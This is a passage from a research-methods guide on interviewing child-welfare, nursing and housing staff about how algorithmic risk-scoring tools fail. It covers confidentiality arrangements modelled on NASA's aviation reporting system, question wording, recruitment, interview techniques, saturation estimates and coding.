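If every supervisor in an office is quicker to investigate poor families, a test that compares each supervisor with the others won't reveal the bias. Reviewers from elsewhere help only if they don't share it. The test is used only to decide whether to punish one person, so the agency can still change the practice, retrain the office and reopen cases. But someone has to look for the pattern by comparing decisions across groups of families, since each decision may look reasonable by itself. An agency can therefore promise not to punish staff for honest judgements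 they disclose, but it shouldn't promise to leave the office's decisions unexamined.

Dekker's version depends less on sorting people into classes. He favours a forward-looking response aimed at change over a backward-looking one aimed at punishment. In his view, people are accountable when they give an account of what happened. This suits interviewers, who need that account and have no power to punish anyone.

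### How aviation gets pilots to report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

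The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can punish pilots, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules.

A pilot who accidentally descends below her assigned altitude sends NASA a report, with her name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA can use the strip to contact her if something is unclear, then stamps it with the time and returns it without keeping a copy. Its analysts delete anything else in the report that could identify her. The FAA can't ask for the original or use the report to punish her. But if the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with her name attached.

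If the FAA learns about the descent from another source, it can still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. She must also have sent her report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it, and she can use the returned strip to prove that she sent it.

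The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report, and the pilots' association AOPA notes in its guidance, *NASA ASRS Reports*, that they often file to get it. NASA says it also protects its independence by barring analysts from continuing to work for the FAA or airlines. To find analysts who understand the reports, it says, it recruits active and retired pilots as well as retired controllers and mechanics.

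By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In 2021, the FAA said that there had never been a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. These are good reasons to think people trust the system, but NASA calls the number of accidents it has prevented unknowable. The system is also less separate from employers than it sounds, because airlines' own reporting programmes supply about 107,000 of the 126,000 aviation reports that NASA expects in a year, according to its *Supporting Statement*, filed in September 2025.

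A child-welfare agency or hospital can have someone outside its chain of command receive the reports, such as a university team that includes a retired screener from another county. The team can destroy the link between names and reports after asking follow-up questions. The employer can offer a written waiver with stated conditions and announce the exceptions before anyone reports.

The waiver needs changes, though. The FAA's promise covers only the FAA's own penalties, and a screener may be more afraid of her manager. NASA also runs a sister system for railways, which is a closer model because its agreements with rail companies also protect reporters from action by their employers. Even an employer's waiver can't stop a court or a nursing board from acting. The aviation system receives about 10,000 reports a month, which makes it hard to identify a pilot. An agency can't match that volume,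 and a screener in a team of ten would be easy to identify.

### What to settle with management before recruiting

The interviewer should get a signed agreement from the manager who ordered the study and from whoever controls discipline, usually the head of human resources. A manager's assurance that the organisation has a just culture isn't enough. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, writes that it often hears this claim from organisations whose conduct contradicts it, and that the fault frequently lies in human-resources procedures. The interviewer should read the disciplinary policy and ask what happened the last time an override ended badly.

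The agreement should state that the study is about the tool, and that management won't use anything from the interviews for discipline or appraisal. It should explicitly mention workarounds, including those that broke a rule. Managers should also agree not to try to find out who took part or who said what.

Requests for case files can expose staff to management before the first interview. If the interviewer asks for 30 files, management learns which 30 decisions interest her and can look up who made them. She could instead request 150 files, use 30 and not tell management which ones she used.

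Only the research team should see recordings and transcripts. It should store them outside the employer's systems and keep the list that links names to transcripts in a separate place. The agreement should give dates for deleting the recordings and the list, because a court may be able to order the team to hand over whatever still exists. Journalists and lawyers may also be able to obtain a public agency's documents through a records request. NASA relies on two exemptions in federal law to protect the names of people who report to it, and an interviewer needs legal advice on which protections, if any, cover her. Management may correct factual errors in a draft report but shouldn't be able to veto its findings.

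The interviewer may still have to disclose some of what she hears. If a screener describes a child who is in danger now, the interviewer must act on it, and local law may require her to report it. She may also have to report a crime, and a court order may force her to disclose what a participant said. If she hears about a malfunction that is still producing wrong scores, she should alert the people who run the tool the same day, without naming her source. She should explain all this before the interview starts, so that participants can decide what to tell her. She should also call the interviews confidential, not anonymous, since she knows who is speaking.

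The interviewer usually can't guarantee that speaking up will get the tool fixed, and staff whose earlier warnings changed nothing may not believe a promise that it will. She can instead promise to send participants a summary of the findings by a certain date, and no later than management receives it. If managers have agreed, she can also promise a written reply stating what they will and won't change. Hearing back matters to people who report. In *Learning from patient safety incidents*, a study of a recovery unit, nurses described reporting as a closed loop between the person who reported and management, and were frustrated that they heard so little afterwards.

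### Protecting people in a team of ten

Removing names does little to hide people's identities in a small team. Suppose a hotline has ten screeners, three of whom work nights, and only one of those three has more than ten years' experience. If the interviewer's report quotes "an experienced night screener", everyone in the office will know who it is. The report should leave out job title, shift, sex and length of service unless the finding depends on them. If the finding does depend on them, the interviewer can combine the team with similar teams elsewhere or describe the finding without a quotation.

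Pseudonyms can make staff easier to identify. If "Anna" mentions her night shifts on page 4, a former job in a school on page 9 and a workaround on page 15, readers can put the three together. It is safer to leave quotations unlabelled and to reword distinctive phrases.

Managers can search the tool's log, so they could use details from an interview to identify the people involved. An account of a referral from a school nurse in March with a score of 19 may match only one record, and that record has the supervisor's name on it. The interviewer can give a range instead of the exact score, leave out the month and change details that don't affect the point. She should note that she has altered the case, and check with the participant that it still describes the failure correctly.

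Counts can identify people too. Reporting that all ten screeners rerun the tool with altered details exposes the whole team, and reporting that nine do exposes those nine to a manager who knows that the tenth never would. "Several screeners" is vaguer but safer, as long as the interviewer hasn't told anyone how many people she spoke to. Inviting all ten and holding the interviews away from the office also make it harder to work out who agreed to talk.

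### Wording the questions

The interviewer can ask for the same information with or without an accusation.

| Accusing question | What it assumes | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you ignore the score? | She paid it no attention | What did you know about this family that the score left out? |
| Why didn't you follow the procedure? | The procedure was workable | Can you take me through a referral like this one, from the call to the decision? |
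| Did you change his employment answer to get a lower score? | She meant to cheat | How did you decide whether his odd jobs counted as employment? |
| Don't you trust the tool? | Trust is the right attitude | When does the score help you, and when doesn't it? |
| How could you miss the alert? | She should have seen it | What else was happening when the alert came up? |

Neutral questions can also contain assumptions. Asking the screener what she knew that the score left out assumes she knew something extra. She may have had no extra information and just thought 19 was too high, or she may never have opened the score. The interviewer should be ready to accept "nothing" as an answer, and it is often better to let her describe the whole case before asking about the score. The question about odd jobs doesn't accuse the officer of anything, but she may not volunteer that she tried both answers.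 The interviewer could then ask whether she ever checks how a different answer would change the result, and remind her what management has agreed to.

An interviewer who tries hard to avoid blaming staff can invite complaints about the software instead. "What problems has the tool caused you?" implies that it has caused some, so a polite participant will find one to report. A participant who hears that other offices have had a terrible time with the tool will do the same. Nodding at every criticism and going quiet when someone praises the tool has the same effect.

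A question is loaded if a screener who thinks the tool is excellent would have to contradict the interviewer to answer it. It also helps to ask everyone about particular cases, including some in which they agreed with the score and one in which the score turned out to be right and they were wrong. Someone who can describe times when the score was right and times when it was wrong is easier to believe about either, though a person with only complaints may have used the tool while it was performing unusually badly. The order of the questions also matters, and the best order depends on the interview method.

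### Recruiting through the employer or the union

An employer can give the interviewer a complete staff list, time during working hours and access to people who like the tool. But it can also choose whom to put forward, and staff may assume that their manager will hear whatever they say. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, a large American nurses' union, 60 percent of nurses said they didn't trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI, according to the Advisory Board (2024), a health-care research firm. People who feel that way may decline an interview arranged by management or answer questions cautiously.

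Unions can reach those people without telling management who took part. But members may have heard the union's case against the software many times. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes National Nurses United as one of the earliest and most forceful labour critics of AI at work, though it doesn't reject the technology outright. The union used its 2024 survey to call for an immediate pause on AI in health care.

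The AI Now study, published in November 2026, recruited only members of this union. El Financiero, a Mexican newspaper, reports that Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states between April and June, then a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. The researchers used pseudonyms to protect participants. The focus groups must have been very small, which gives each person more time to speak, but participants still hear one another, and a researcher can't guarantee that they won't repeat what was said.

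One tool in the study, Timpani, forecasts staffing needs and assigns shifts at more than 130 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare. Nurses said it had scheduled them for six days in a row, ignored requests for time off and, in one case, left an intensive-care shift dangerously short of staff. HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure the tool's effects.

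HCA is right if the question is how often these things happen. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how common the experiences are, or whether they differ between for-profit, non-profit and public hospitals. But a small sample can still reveal failures. If a problem affects 10 percent of nurses, a random group of 16 has an 81 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If it affects 1 percent, the chance is 15 percent. These 16 weren't a random group, and nurses with bad experiences were probably more likely to volunteer, which makes the sample more useful for finding failures but less reliable for estimating how common they are.

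HCA says that nurses get 98 percent of their shift preferences across millions of shifts a year. Even if that is correct, 20,000 of every million preferences are refused, so the nurses' stories could also be true. The average also doesn't show whether the refusals fall on the same few people.

A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the study calls Luke, said that nobody at his facility could change the published schedule and that a team in Nashville controlled it. But HCA says nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patient care requires it. Both could be right if nursing leaders have a power that Luke has never seen them use. His hospital's list of who can edit schedules and its record of edits would show whether they have this power and whether they use it.

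The AI Now Institute describes its health-care research as participatory and "action-oriented", and the study argues that hospitals are adopting AI haphazardly and at significant risk to workers and patients. The researchers' open position doesn't justify dismissing what nurses told them, but it is a reason to check how they questioned nurses and whether they sought out any who like the tools.

In December 2026, nurses from HCA hospitals protested in Tampa against the company's contracts with Palantir, which had worked with HCA on Timpani. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports a union survey of 256 Timpani users, which found that the software made understaffed shifts more likely. Palantir had earlier called the union's claims baseless. The survey has 16 times as many nurses as the focus groups, but it comes from the same source, a union that was campaigning to end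 the contracts, so the larger number does little to answer HCA's objection.

The interviewer should recruit through both the employer and the union. She can get the full staff list from the employer, write to everyone on it directly, and ask the union to tell its members that the study is independent. She should record how she recruited each participant and keep that record as secure as the names. If nurses from both routes separately describe the same gap in the schedule on the same ward, recruitment is unlikely to explain why their accounts match. If only the union's volunteers mention the gap, she should check the rota for those dates before deciding they are exaggerating, since the others may have been afraid to bring it up.

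## Choosing a method and conducting the interviews

Once management has signed the agreement and the interviewer has her list of cases, she has to choose a method. She can ask a screener to recall a decision, watch the screener make one, play back a recording of a team making one, or show the screener a drawing of a different tool and ask what they would do with it. Each method picks up failures that the others miss, and each can produce confident but wrong answers.

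### Five methods compared

| Method | What it reveals | What it costs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured interview | Reasons for past decisions, including rare ones | An hour or so per person | Memory changes, and routine cases drop out of it |
| Contextual inquiry | Habits and small workarounds that staff no longer notice | Access to the workplace and to confidential records | Staff may work by the book while someone watches |
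| Observation, then interview | Fast work that nobody can interrupt | Long waits, then an interview the same day | Staff may supply a reason for something they did by habit |
| Recorded meetings | What people said at the time, word for word | Consent from everyone present, and many hours of listening | Silent disagreement leaves no trace |
| Sketches or comics | Views on parts of the tool that staff normally can't see | Careful preparation of accurate materials | Answers are hypothetical, and the materials teach people what to criticise |

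In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer has a list of topics but can follow up on the answers. It is usually the cheapest method, and it can cover decisions made months ago. But if a screener mildly doubted a score in March and learned in June that the child had been hurt, she may remember the doubt as a strong one. She is also unlikely to mention scores that are slightly too low every day, because nothing about them stands out.

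Contextual inquiry is an interview held while the person does her real work and explains it. The interviewer might see a screener correct a birth date and rerun the tool, which she does so routinely that she would never have mentioned it. However, the interviewer may not see a failure during the visit. If a tool gives a misleading result once in 50 referrals and a screener handles 20 a day, the chance of seeing a failure in a day is about 33 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰).

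The screener may also behave differently because someone is watching, which the interviewer can check using the tool's log. If she normally reruns the tool on one referral in ten but never does so during the visit, she is on her best behaviour, and the interviewer should keep visiting until her usual habits return.

A nurse answering an alarm or a pretrial officer in a bail hearing can't stop to explain what they are doing, so the interviewer has to watch, note the times and ask afterwards, preferably the same day. She should ask what happened before asking why, because people can usually give a sensible reason for anything they have done.

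Recordings, like those that researchers made of Douglas County's RED meetings, don't depend on memory, and a second researcher can listen to them too. But collecting disagreements this way is slow. If a team discusses ten referrals a morning and openly disputes one score in ten, it takes 30 mornings to record 30 disputes. A junior caseworker who thinks the score is right and her supervisor is wrong may say nothing in the meeting, so it helps to interview her alone afterwards.

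Whatever the method, the interviewer should read the manuals first. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005), a collection of interview templates, describes a study of experts who interpret aerial photographs, in which it would have been senseless to use their time asking what limestone is. But an interviewer studying a risk score should still ask staff what the score means, even though she already knows, because manuals won't reveal misunderstandings such as a caseworker's belief that a 20 means certain removal.

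Manuals also omit what experienced people have worked out for themselves. One weather forecaster told Hoffman's team that she judged fog by how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected pilots to be grounded until after lunch. A screener may have similar rules about scores, but an interviewer will hear them only if she asks about particular days and families.

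### The critical incident technique

In *The critical incident technique*, Flanagan (1954) set out a way of studying a job through detailed accounts of particular events in which someone did it well or badly. He developed it from wartime work on selecting American aircrews. Its main advantage for studying software is that an interviewer can say "Tell me about the last time you thought the tool was wrong" instead of asking a screener whether the tool is accurate, which she can't answer.

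AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique* begins with choosing the incident. If the interviewer has no type of event in mind, she can ask staff for recent events that were challenging or risky. She then interviews the person who made the main decision. In Allegheny, the screener recommends and the supervisor decides, so an interviewer there should talk to both separately.

Next, the interviewer asks for the whole story from beginning to end. She uses it to build a timeline of what physically happened and what the person noticed and thought, with the time and length of each event. For a hospital alert, the timeline would include when the alarm sounded and when the nurse decided it was false.

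With 20 or 30 such accounts, the interviewer can sort the incidents by what went wrong. For example, five accounts of families who had moved from another county might share a cause that none of the five screeners had recognised.

The Usability Body of Knowledge, an online reference for designers, notes that people may not report routine incidents and may distort or forget events if they are interviewed long afterwards. It also recommends collecting events in which someone prevented a loss or corrected an error. This is good advice for studying risk scores, because a supervisor who catches a bad score every week may see that as part of her job rather than as an incident.

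Interviewers can reduce memory errors by asking staff about their most recent case rather than their most memorable one. Staff tell memorable cases well because they have told them before, but a story retold around the office for two years has usually lost the details that made the decision difficult.

### The critical decision method, worked through one override

The critical decision method is a longer interview in which the person goes over a single incident several times. According to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on the psychologist Gary Klein's website, Klein developed it with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco in a project on fireground commanders, the officers in charge at a fire. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes it as an extension of the critical incident technique, with prepared questions, called probes,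 about how the person understood the situation and chose what to do. Hoffman's shorter version, the Recent Case Walkthrough, has an account, a timeline, a corrected timeline and a round of probes. In fuller versions, the interviewer also asks what would have changed the decision.

This example of an override is invented and set at a hotline with defaults like Allegheny's. In March, a neighbour reported that two children, aged 9 and 12, were playing in the road after school. The score was 19, so the default was to investigate, but the supervisor closed the referral. The interviewer meets her in May.

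The interviewer asks the supervisor to tell the story from the start and doesn't interrupt. The supervisor says that the neighbour complains constantly, that the school told her the children were fine, and that the score of 19 came from a grandmother who had died years earlier but was still listed on the referral. The interviewer has not yet mentioned the score. If she had opened with it, the supervisor would probably have told the story as a defence of her override.

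The interviewer writes a timeline of the events, reads it back and asks for corrections. She brings out the log only after this, and offers it as a memory aid so that the supervisor doesn't feel caught out.

| Order | As the supervisor first remembered it | After she had seen the log and the phone record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The neighbour calls | 4:10 p.m.: the neighbour calls |
| 2 | She phones the school | 4:35: the screener runs the tool, which gives 19 |
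| 3 | She opens the referral and sees 19 | 4:41: she opens the referral and sees 19 |
| 4 | She overrides the default | 4:50: she phones the school |
| 5 | | 5:05: she overrides the default |

The correction changes what the case shows about the tool. In her first account, she had already checked on the children before the score came, so it made no difference. In the corrected account, she phoned the school nine minutes after seeing the score of 19, and she agrees that she called because of it. The tool influenced her work even though she rejected its recommendation, and an override rate would not have shown that influence.

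The interviewer then looks for decision points, moments when the supervisor could have done something else. She could have accepted the default at 4:41, asked the screener to call the neighbour back at 4:50, or left the referral open until morning at 5:05. The supervisor says she never considered accepting the default but did think about waiting. She decided against it because the office tries to clear its referrals the same day, which is a workload issue that the tool's designers can't fix.

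At each decision point, the interviewer asks what cues the supervisor noticed and where she found them. Hoffman's probes cover what information the person used, how the case compared with typical ones, when she looked at any guidance and how she knew whether to trust it. The questions about guidance produce the most useful answers if the interviewer treats the score as guidance. The supervisor had noticed that three of the seven earlier reports came from the same phone number, and that the neighbour spent half the call on a dispute about parking. When the interviewer asks how she knew that the grandmother had raised the score, she says, "It always does that." This is a theory, so the interviewer asks for another case in which it happened.

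She also asks what a new supervisor would have missed, and is told it would be the phone number, which is on a separate screen that newcomers rarely open. A trainer could use that detail right away, regardless of what is true about the grandmother.

The supervisor says she would have sent an investigator if the children had been 3 and 5. She would also have sent one if the school had been closed, because she would have had nothing else to go on. If the score had been 9, she would have closed the referral without phoning anyone.

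These hypothetical answers are the weakest evidence in the interview, but they suggest two things to look for. The same family might have been investigated if the neighbour had called at six o'clock, so the interviewer can look at whether overrides of high scores are rarer in the evenings and during school holidays. This supervisor also checks further when the score is high and relaxes when it is low, so she may miss a score that is wrongly low.

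Klein and MacGregor recommend the method especially for studying highly skilled people, and Hoffman calls a rich understanding of expert knowledge a "gold standard" for a field. Someone investigating disagreements with a tool can't assume the expert was right, because that is what she is trying to find out. Some of the ready-made questions also tend to elicit successes. Hoffman's Knowledge Audit, another template, includes an excellent question about times when the equipment indicated one thing and the person's judgement another. It also includes a question about occasions when the person noticed something that others missed, which encourages flattering stories, although it follows this with a question about whether the person was right. The interviewer should also ask about an override that the supervisor later regretted.

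General questions about the tool belong at the end, because a supervisor who has just said the scores are useless will tend to choose memories that support that view. Going through one case this thoroughly will probably take most of an hour, so an interviewer with 30 cases might use the full method on ten and ask for a simple account of the others.

### Showing screeners a different tool

Staff who can't see what goes into a score find it hard to say what is wrong with it. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem by showing Allegheny's screeners and supervisors possible changes to the screening tool and asking for their reactions. They interviewed 12 people on two visits over two weeks. They started with three ideas and added seven more based on what they saw and heard on the first visit. Sketches illustrated seven of the ten.

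The researchers asked questions such as how participants might use an idea, whether it would influence their decisions and what they would change. For seven of the ten ideas, they also asked how helpful it looked. The other three were meant to draw out suggestions. One sketch listed the factors that had raised the score alongside facts the tool had not considered. Another let staff remove a person or a factor and see the new score. A third showed the score's uncertainty as a curve over the scale, and a fourth showed what had happened in the three most similar past cases.

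All eight people who saw the adjustable score expected it to help. Six of eight liked the list of factors. Reactions to the uncertainty curve were mixed, and two supervisors said they would just read off its highest point. Six of nine thought similar cases would be at least somewhat useful, but one supervisor rejected the idea: "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case."

The reasons are more valuable than the ratings because, in explaining their ratings, participants described how they thought the existing tool failed. When discussing the adjustable score, participants recalled having to list relatives who had died or had no part in the child's life, and they believed these people had too much effect on the result. A supervisor wondered how to allow for a father who had gone to jail ten years earlier and had since turned his life around. A screener objected that feuding neighbours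 who keep reporting each other raise a family's score regardless of what is happening in the home. Another recalled a child with serious behavioural problems who got a low score. The child had been treated in another county, and the screener believed those records were missing. Staff sent the referral for investigation despite the low score.

Each of these complaints could be checked against the data. The interviewer might not have heard them by asking directly about errors, but the sketches gave people a reason to go back over how they used the tool.

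The ratings deserve less weight because nobody used a working version. Kawakami and colleagues say that only a more realistic test could separate what staff say from what they would do. A screener with a queue of calls may never adjust a score, even if she liked the option in an interview. If she does adjust it, and removes every factor she doubts, the score may end up reflecting her own opinion. Two screeners in the study worried about making biased changes, and both wanted the supervisor to see the original score beside the adjusted one.

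Hypothetical questions can also fail because participants don't accept the premise. The researchers asked participants to imagine getting feedback, visible only to them, on their past decisions. Two still feared that management would use it to judge them. Their answers were useful for understanding their real office, but they don't show whether private feedback would help.

In one leading prompt, the researchers asked whether the tool might be predicting a different kind of risk from the one workers had in mind. All five people who heard this agreed, but agreement with an interviewer's suggestion is poor evidence. One screener gave better evidence when she explained that screeners ask whether a child will be harmed soon, while the tool deals with removal from home. The county's documents confirm that the tool predicts removal.

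All 12 participants worked at a single site where the tool had been in place for years. The researchers note that this long familiarity could have made participants' suggestions more cautious or more critical. The interviews took place during working hours and some participants ran out of time, so different people judged different ideas. The numbers are far too weak to show that the adjustable score, at eight out of eight, was better than the list of factors, at six out of eight.

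### Using comics to discuss a housing score

Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, had a harder task because many of their participants had never seen the tool. A county was using it to prioritize people for scarce housing. The tool uses government records to estimate how likely a homeless person is, in the next 12 months, to visit an emergency room more than four times, have a mental-health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (the public health insurance for people on low incomes), or be booked into jail. It then gives the person a score from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning higher priority.

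The researchers interviewed 21 people one at a time: 4 county workers who ran the tool, 5 staff of non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. Sessions lasted 108 minutes on average, and participants received $60 per session. The researchers drew eight short comics, one for each part of the tool's design, such as the data it learns from or the outcomes it predicts.

Each comic opened with a few panels that explained a choice the designers had faced. The participant then saw a blank panel and answered an open question. Next, the researchers shared some earlier participants' answers without names, so that a county worker and a homeless person could respond to each other without meeting. After that, they revealed the last panel, which showed what the county actually does. The main character had no stated gender, and participants could talk about this character when they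 didn't want to talk about themselves.

County workers described scores they believed were wrong. One had met a man diagnosed with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years but scored only 3. Another described someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops and moves into a tent. The worker thought this person's health had probably got worse, although the records would show fewer visits.

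The workers felt they could do little about such cases. Officially, they can run an alternative assessment based on a questionnaire when they believe the score doesn't reflect how vulnerable someone is, but one worker said, "we're really not supposed to do that." In rare cases they can also ask for special priority, which takes a lot of individual effort. The same worker had done this for the man who scored 3. The workers also couldn't see what went into the score. According to one worker, the developers had told her supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage".

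Kuo and colleagues rightly present these as errors that workers believed they had seen. The score predicts contact with hospitals and jails, so a man who avoids both could correctly get a 3 and still be in great danger. His diagnosis might also be missing from the county's data. An engineer could fix a missing record, but if the records are complete, the county has to ask whether hospital and jail visits are a fair measure of need.

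The comics changed what participants knew about the tool, and some participants became more worried as they went along. One service provider said afterwards that the tool's validity caused "great concern". That may be a reasonable reaction to learning how the tool works, but it isn't a report of a failure the provider had noticed at work. Hearing other people's answers could also spread a complaint from one session to the next, so five people raising the same point can't be counted as five independent reports. An interviewer who uses this method should ask about real cases before showing the first comic and note whether each criticism came before or after the participant learned how the tool works.

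Some of the vivid examples people give in interviews are predictions of what the tool would do. One provider said that a 25-year-old woman newly alone on the street "would return like a zero or one". The scale starts at 1, and the providers didn't run the tool. The provider may well be right that people with short records get low scores, but nobody in the interview had seen this woman's score.

The county workers heard about the study through their supervisor and met the researchers in the county's building. They still criticised the tool freely, though they may have held back more than they said. The researchers gave the tool a pseudonym, but the county reports in their bibliography identify it as Allegheny's. Citing a site's technical documents undoes its disguise, which is a particular risk here because the quotations came from only four workers.

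### Whom to interview

Klein and MacGregor list several problems with finding experts. Senior people are often too busy, so the organisation offers juniors. Skilled people who dislike talking may refuse a long interview. Managers judge expertise by rank or length of service, which can be poor guides to ability, and experts may be unwilling to contradict each other in public. Hoffman suggests combining a person's career history with measures of performance and the opinions of colleagues. At a hotline, the interviewer could ask each screener whom she goes to when a score looks strange, because screeners may repeatedly name someone who is not on the manager's list.

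A study of failures also needs to interview people who aren't experts. New screeners can say what the training left out, and some will have followed a misleading score because they had no reason to doubt it. Senior screeners, who in Allegheny followed the score less closely than juniors did, can compare the work before and after the tool was introduced. Supervisors see disagreements from across a team, but only the ones that reach them.

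An interviewer with time for 20 people might choose six screeners in their first two years, six with long experience, four supervisors and four temporary staff. At least five of the 20 should have recorded few or no overrides, because people who often override scores can say little about the misleading scores that staff accept.

Each screener can discuss two cases, one in which she went against the score and one in which she followed it. It is better not to tell her why the interviewer chose them, because she may think there is nothing to discuss in a case where she followed the score. The interviewer can take her through the referral up to the moment before she saw the score and ask what she thought then. Sometimes she will say that she was about to do the opposite of what she did.

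Where possible, the screener and the supervisor should give separate accounts of the same referral. Former staff are also worth finding because they have less to fear from management, although they may remember an older version of the software.

Some failures are visible only to people outside the office. One of Kuo and colleagues' homeless participants said that her health and family situation had changed completely since the county last recorded them, and that nobody answered when she called to update her details. The worker who read out her score would have had no way of knowing that her record was out of date.

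### When to stop, and what the counts mean

The interviewer can stop when new interviews no longer add new types of failure. A simple calculation, a version of what statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate, shows roughly how close she is:

expected new types in the next interview ≈ types that only one person has mentioned ÷ interviews so far

Suppose 20 interviews have produced 14 types of failure, 5 of which were each reported by only one person. The estimate is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25 new types per interview, so the researcher can expect about one new type in every four further interviews and should carry on. If 30 interviews have produced 16 types, and only 2 of those were each reported by only one person, the estimate falls to about 0.07, or one new type in 15 interviews, and she might reasonably stop.

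The formula assumes that the next participant will resemble the earlier ones. If all 30 worked days, the result doesn't cover nights, so she should calculate separately for any group whose work differs. The result also depends on how finely she divides the types of failure. The list will fill up quickly if "missing records" is one type, but counting treatment in another county and a duplicate identity number separately will take longer and give the engineers something they can repair. A software update can introduce new failures, in which case she has to start interviewing again.

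Even a complete list of failures from interviews doesn't show how common each one is. Suppose a hotline runs the tool on 6,000 referrals a year, and 14 of the 20 participants describe a score that was too high because the referral listed a dead relative. They may all be remembering the same notorious referral. They may each have seen a different one, for a total of 14 referrals, or 0.2 percent. Or they may each see a new one every week, which over 50 weeks would be 700 referrals, or nearly 12 percent. The interviews are consistent with all three possibilities. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to draw a random sample of referrals and count how many list a person who has died.

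### Coding what people said

Coding means labelling each passage of a transcript so that the researcher can compare it with similar passages elsewhere. Kuo and colleagues gave 1,023 codes to about 38 hours of recordings, then grouped the codes into 65 themes, the 65 into 10 broader themes, and the 10 into 3. This works well for finding out what concerns people. A researcher looking for failures also has to separate what happened, what the worker inferred about the model, and what anyone can check, because staff naturally mix the three.

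In May, the invented supervisor said: "The grandmother was still on the referral, and she died in 2019. The score always shoots up when there's an old relative with a history. I saw the 19 and thought, that's her. The school said the kids were there every day. They were fine."

| Passage | Code | What can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| The grandmother was still listed and died in 2019 | What happened | The referral form and the death record |
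| The score always shoots up for an old relative with a history | Inference about the model | The score for this referral with the grandmother removed |
| She saw the 19 and thought of the grandmother | What happened, as she remembers it | The reason she wrote for the override that day |
| The school said the children were there every day | What happened, at second hand | The attendance record |
| The children were fine | Her judgement | Later reports or injuries, which settle it only in part |

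If the engineers recalculate the score without the grandmother and it falls only from 19 to 18, the supervisor was mostly wrong about what caused it. The mother's seven earlier referrals may explain far more. But the supervisor closed the case because of the neighbour's grudge and the call to the school, and the new score doesn't affect either reason. If the coder had labelled the whole passage "tool overreacts to dead relatives", the engineers would have disproved that claim and might have rejected a good decision because the supervisor's explanation of the score was wrong.

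Two people should code each transcript independently. Kuo and colleagues did have at least two people code each one, but settled differences by discussion and didn't calculate how often the coders agreed, which is normal for the kind of analysis they used. Whether a screener saw something or inferred it has a more definite answer, so here the figure is worth having. Suppose two coders label 50 passages as events or inferences and agree on 42, or 84 percent. If each calls 60 percent of the passages events, they would agree on 52 percent by chance alone (0.6² + 0.4²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes this chance agreement:

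κ = (0.84 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.67 is decent. The eight passages the coders coded differently are worth rereading, because in such passages the speaker has often shifted from reporting what she saw to reporting what she assumed.

Coders should also record where a theory came from. If six screeners say that dead relatives raise the score, each may have noticed it in her own cases, or all six may have heard it from the same trainer. The interviewer can find out by asking each screener when she first thought so and which family she was dealing with then.

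## What staff in public services say goes wrong

Three studies of child-welfare staff give some of the most detailed accounts of how decision-support tools fail in public services. Research on policing and unemployment services adds a little more. Staff at different agencies make similar complaints, and an agency can check most of these complaints against its own data.

### Three studies of child-welfare staff

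Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, about five years after the county introduced its screening tool. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with it, then interviewed all 13 people for an average of about 47 minutes each. The researchers saw the tool in use only 21 times, so most of the accounts of wrong scores come from memory. For another paper, the same team showed staff at this hotline sketches of possible changes, probably on the same visits, so a complaint in both papers may come from one person.

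*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes two years of fieldwork at a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that takes over cases after the state has confirmed abuse or neglect. Saxena observed 80 team meetings and then interviewed 20 staff. Most case managers there quit within two years, so the researchers looked for experienced people. Only two of the 20 were case managers, and the interviews mostly give the views of supervisors and consultants.

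Most of the trouble in Wisconsin came from a tool called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths, or CANS. It began as a 104-item questionnaire to help people share information about a child. The state now also uses the answers to calculate which mental-health services a foster child should get, what level of foster home the child needs (from 1 to 5) and how much to pay the foster parents. Caseworkers complete it every six months, using what the foster parents tell them.

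Eiermann and colleagues transcribed recordings of Douglas County's RED meetings. The county filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings covered 207 referrals. The county had randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, so only some of the discussions include the score. The recordings come from one county soon after the tool's launch, and the caseworkers knew researchers would study them.

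When a score clashed with a team's decision, caseworkers usually defended the decision by arguing that the model gave too much weight to old records or to particular risk factors, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked facts about the family's present circumstances.

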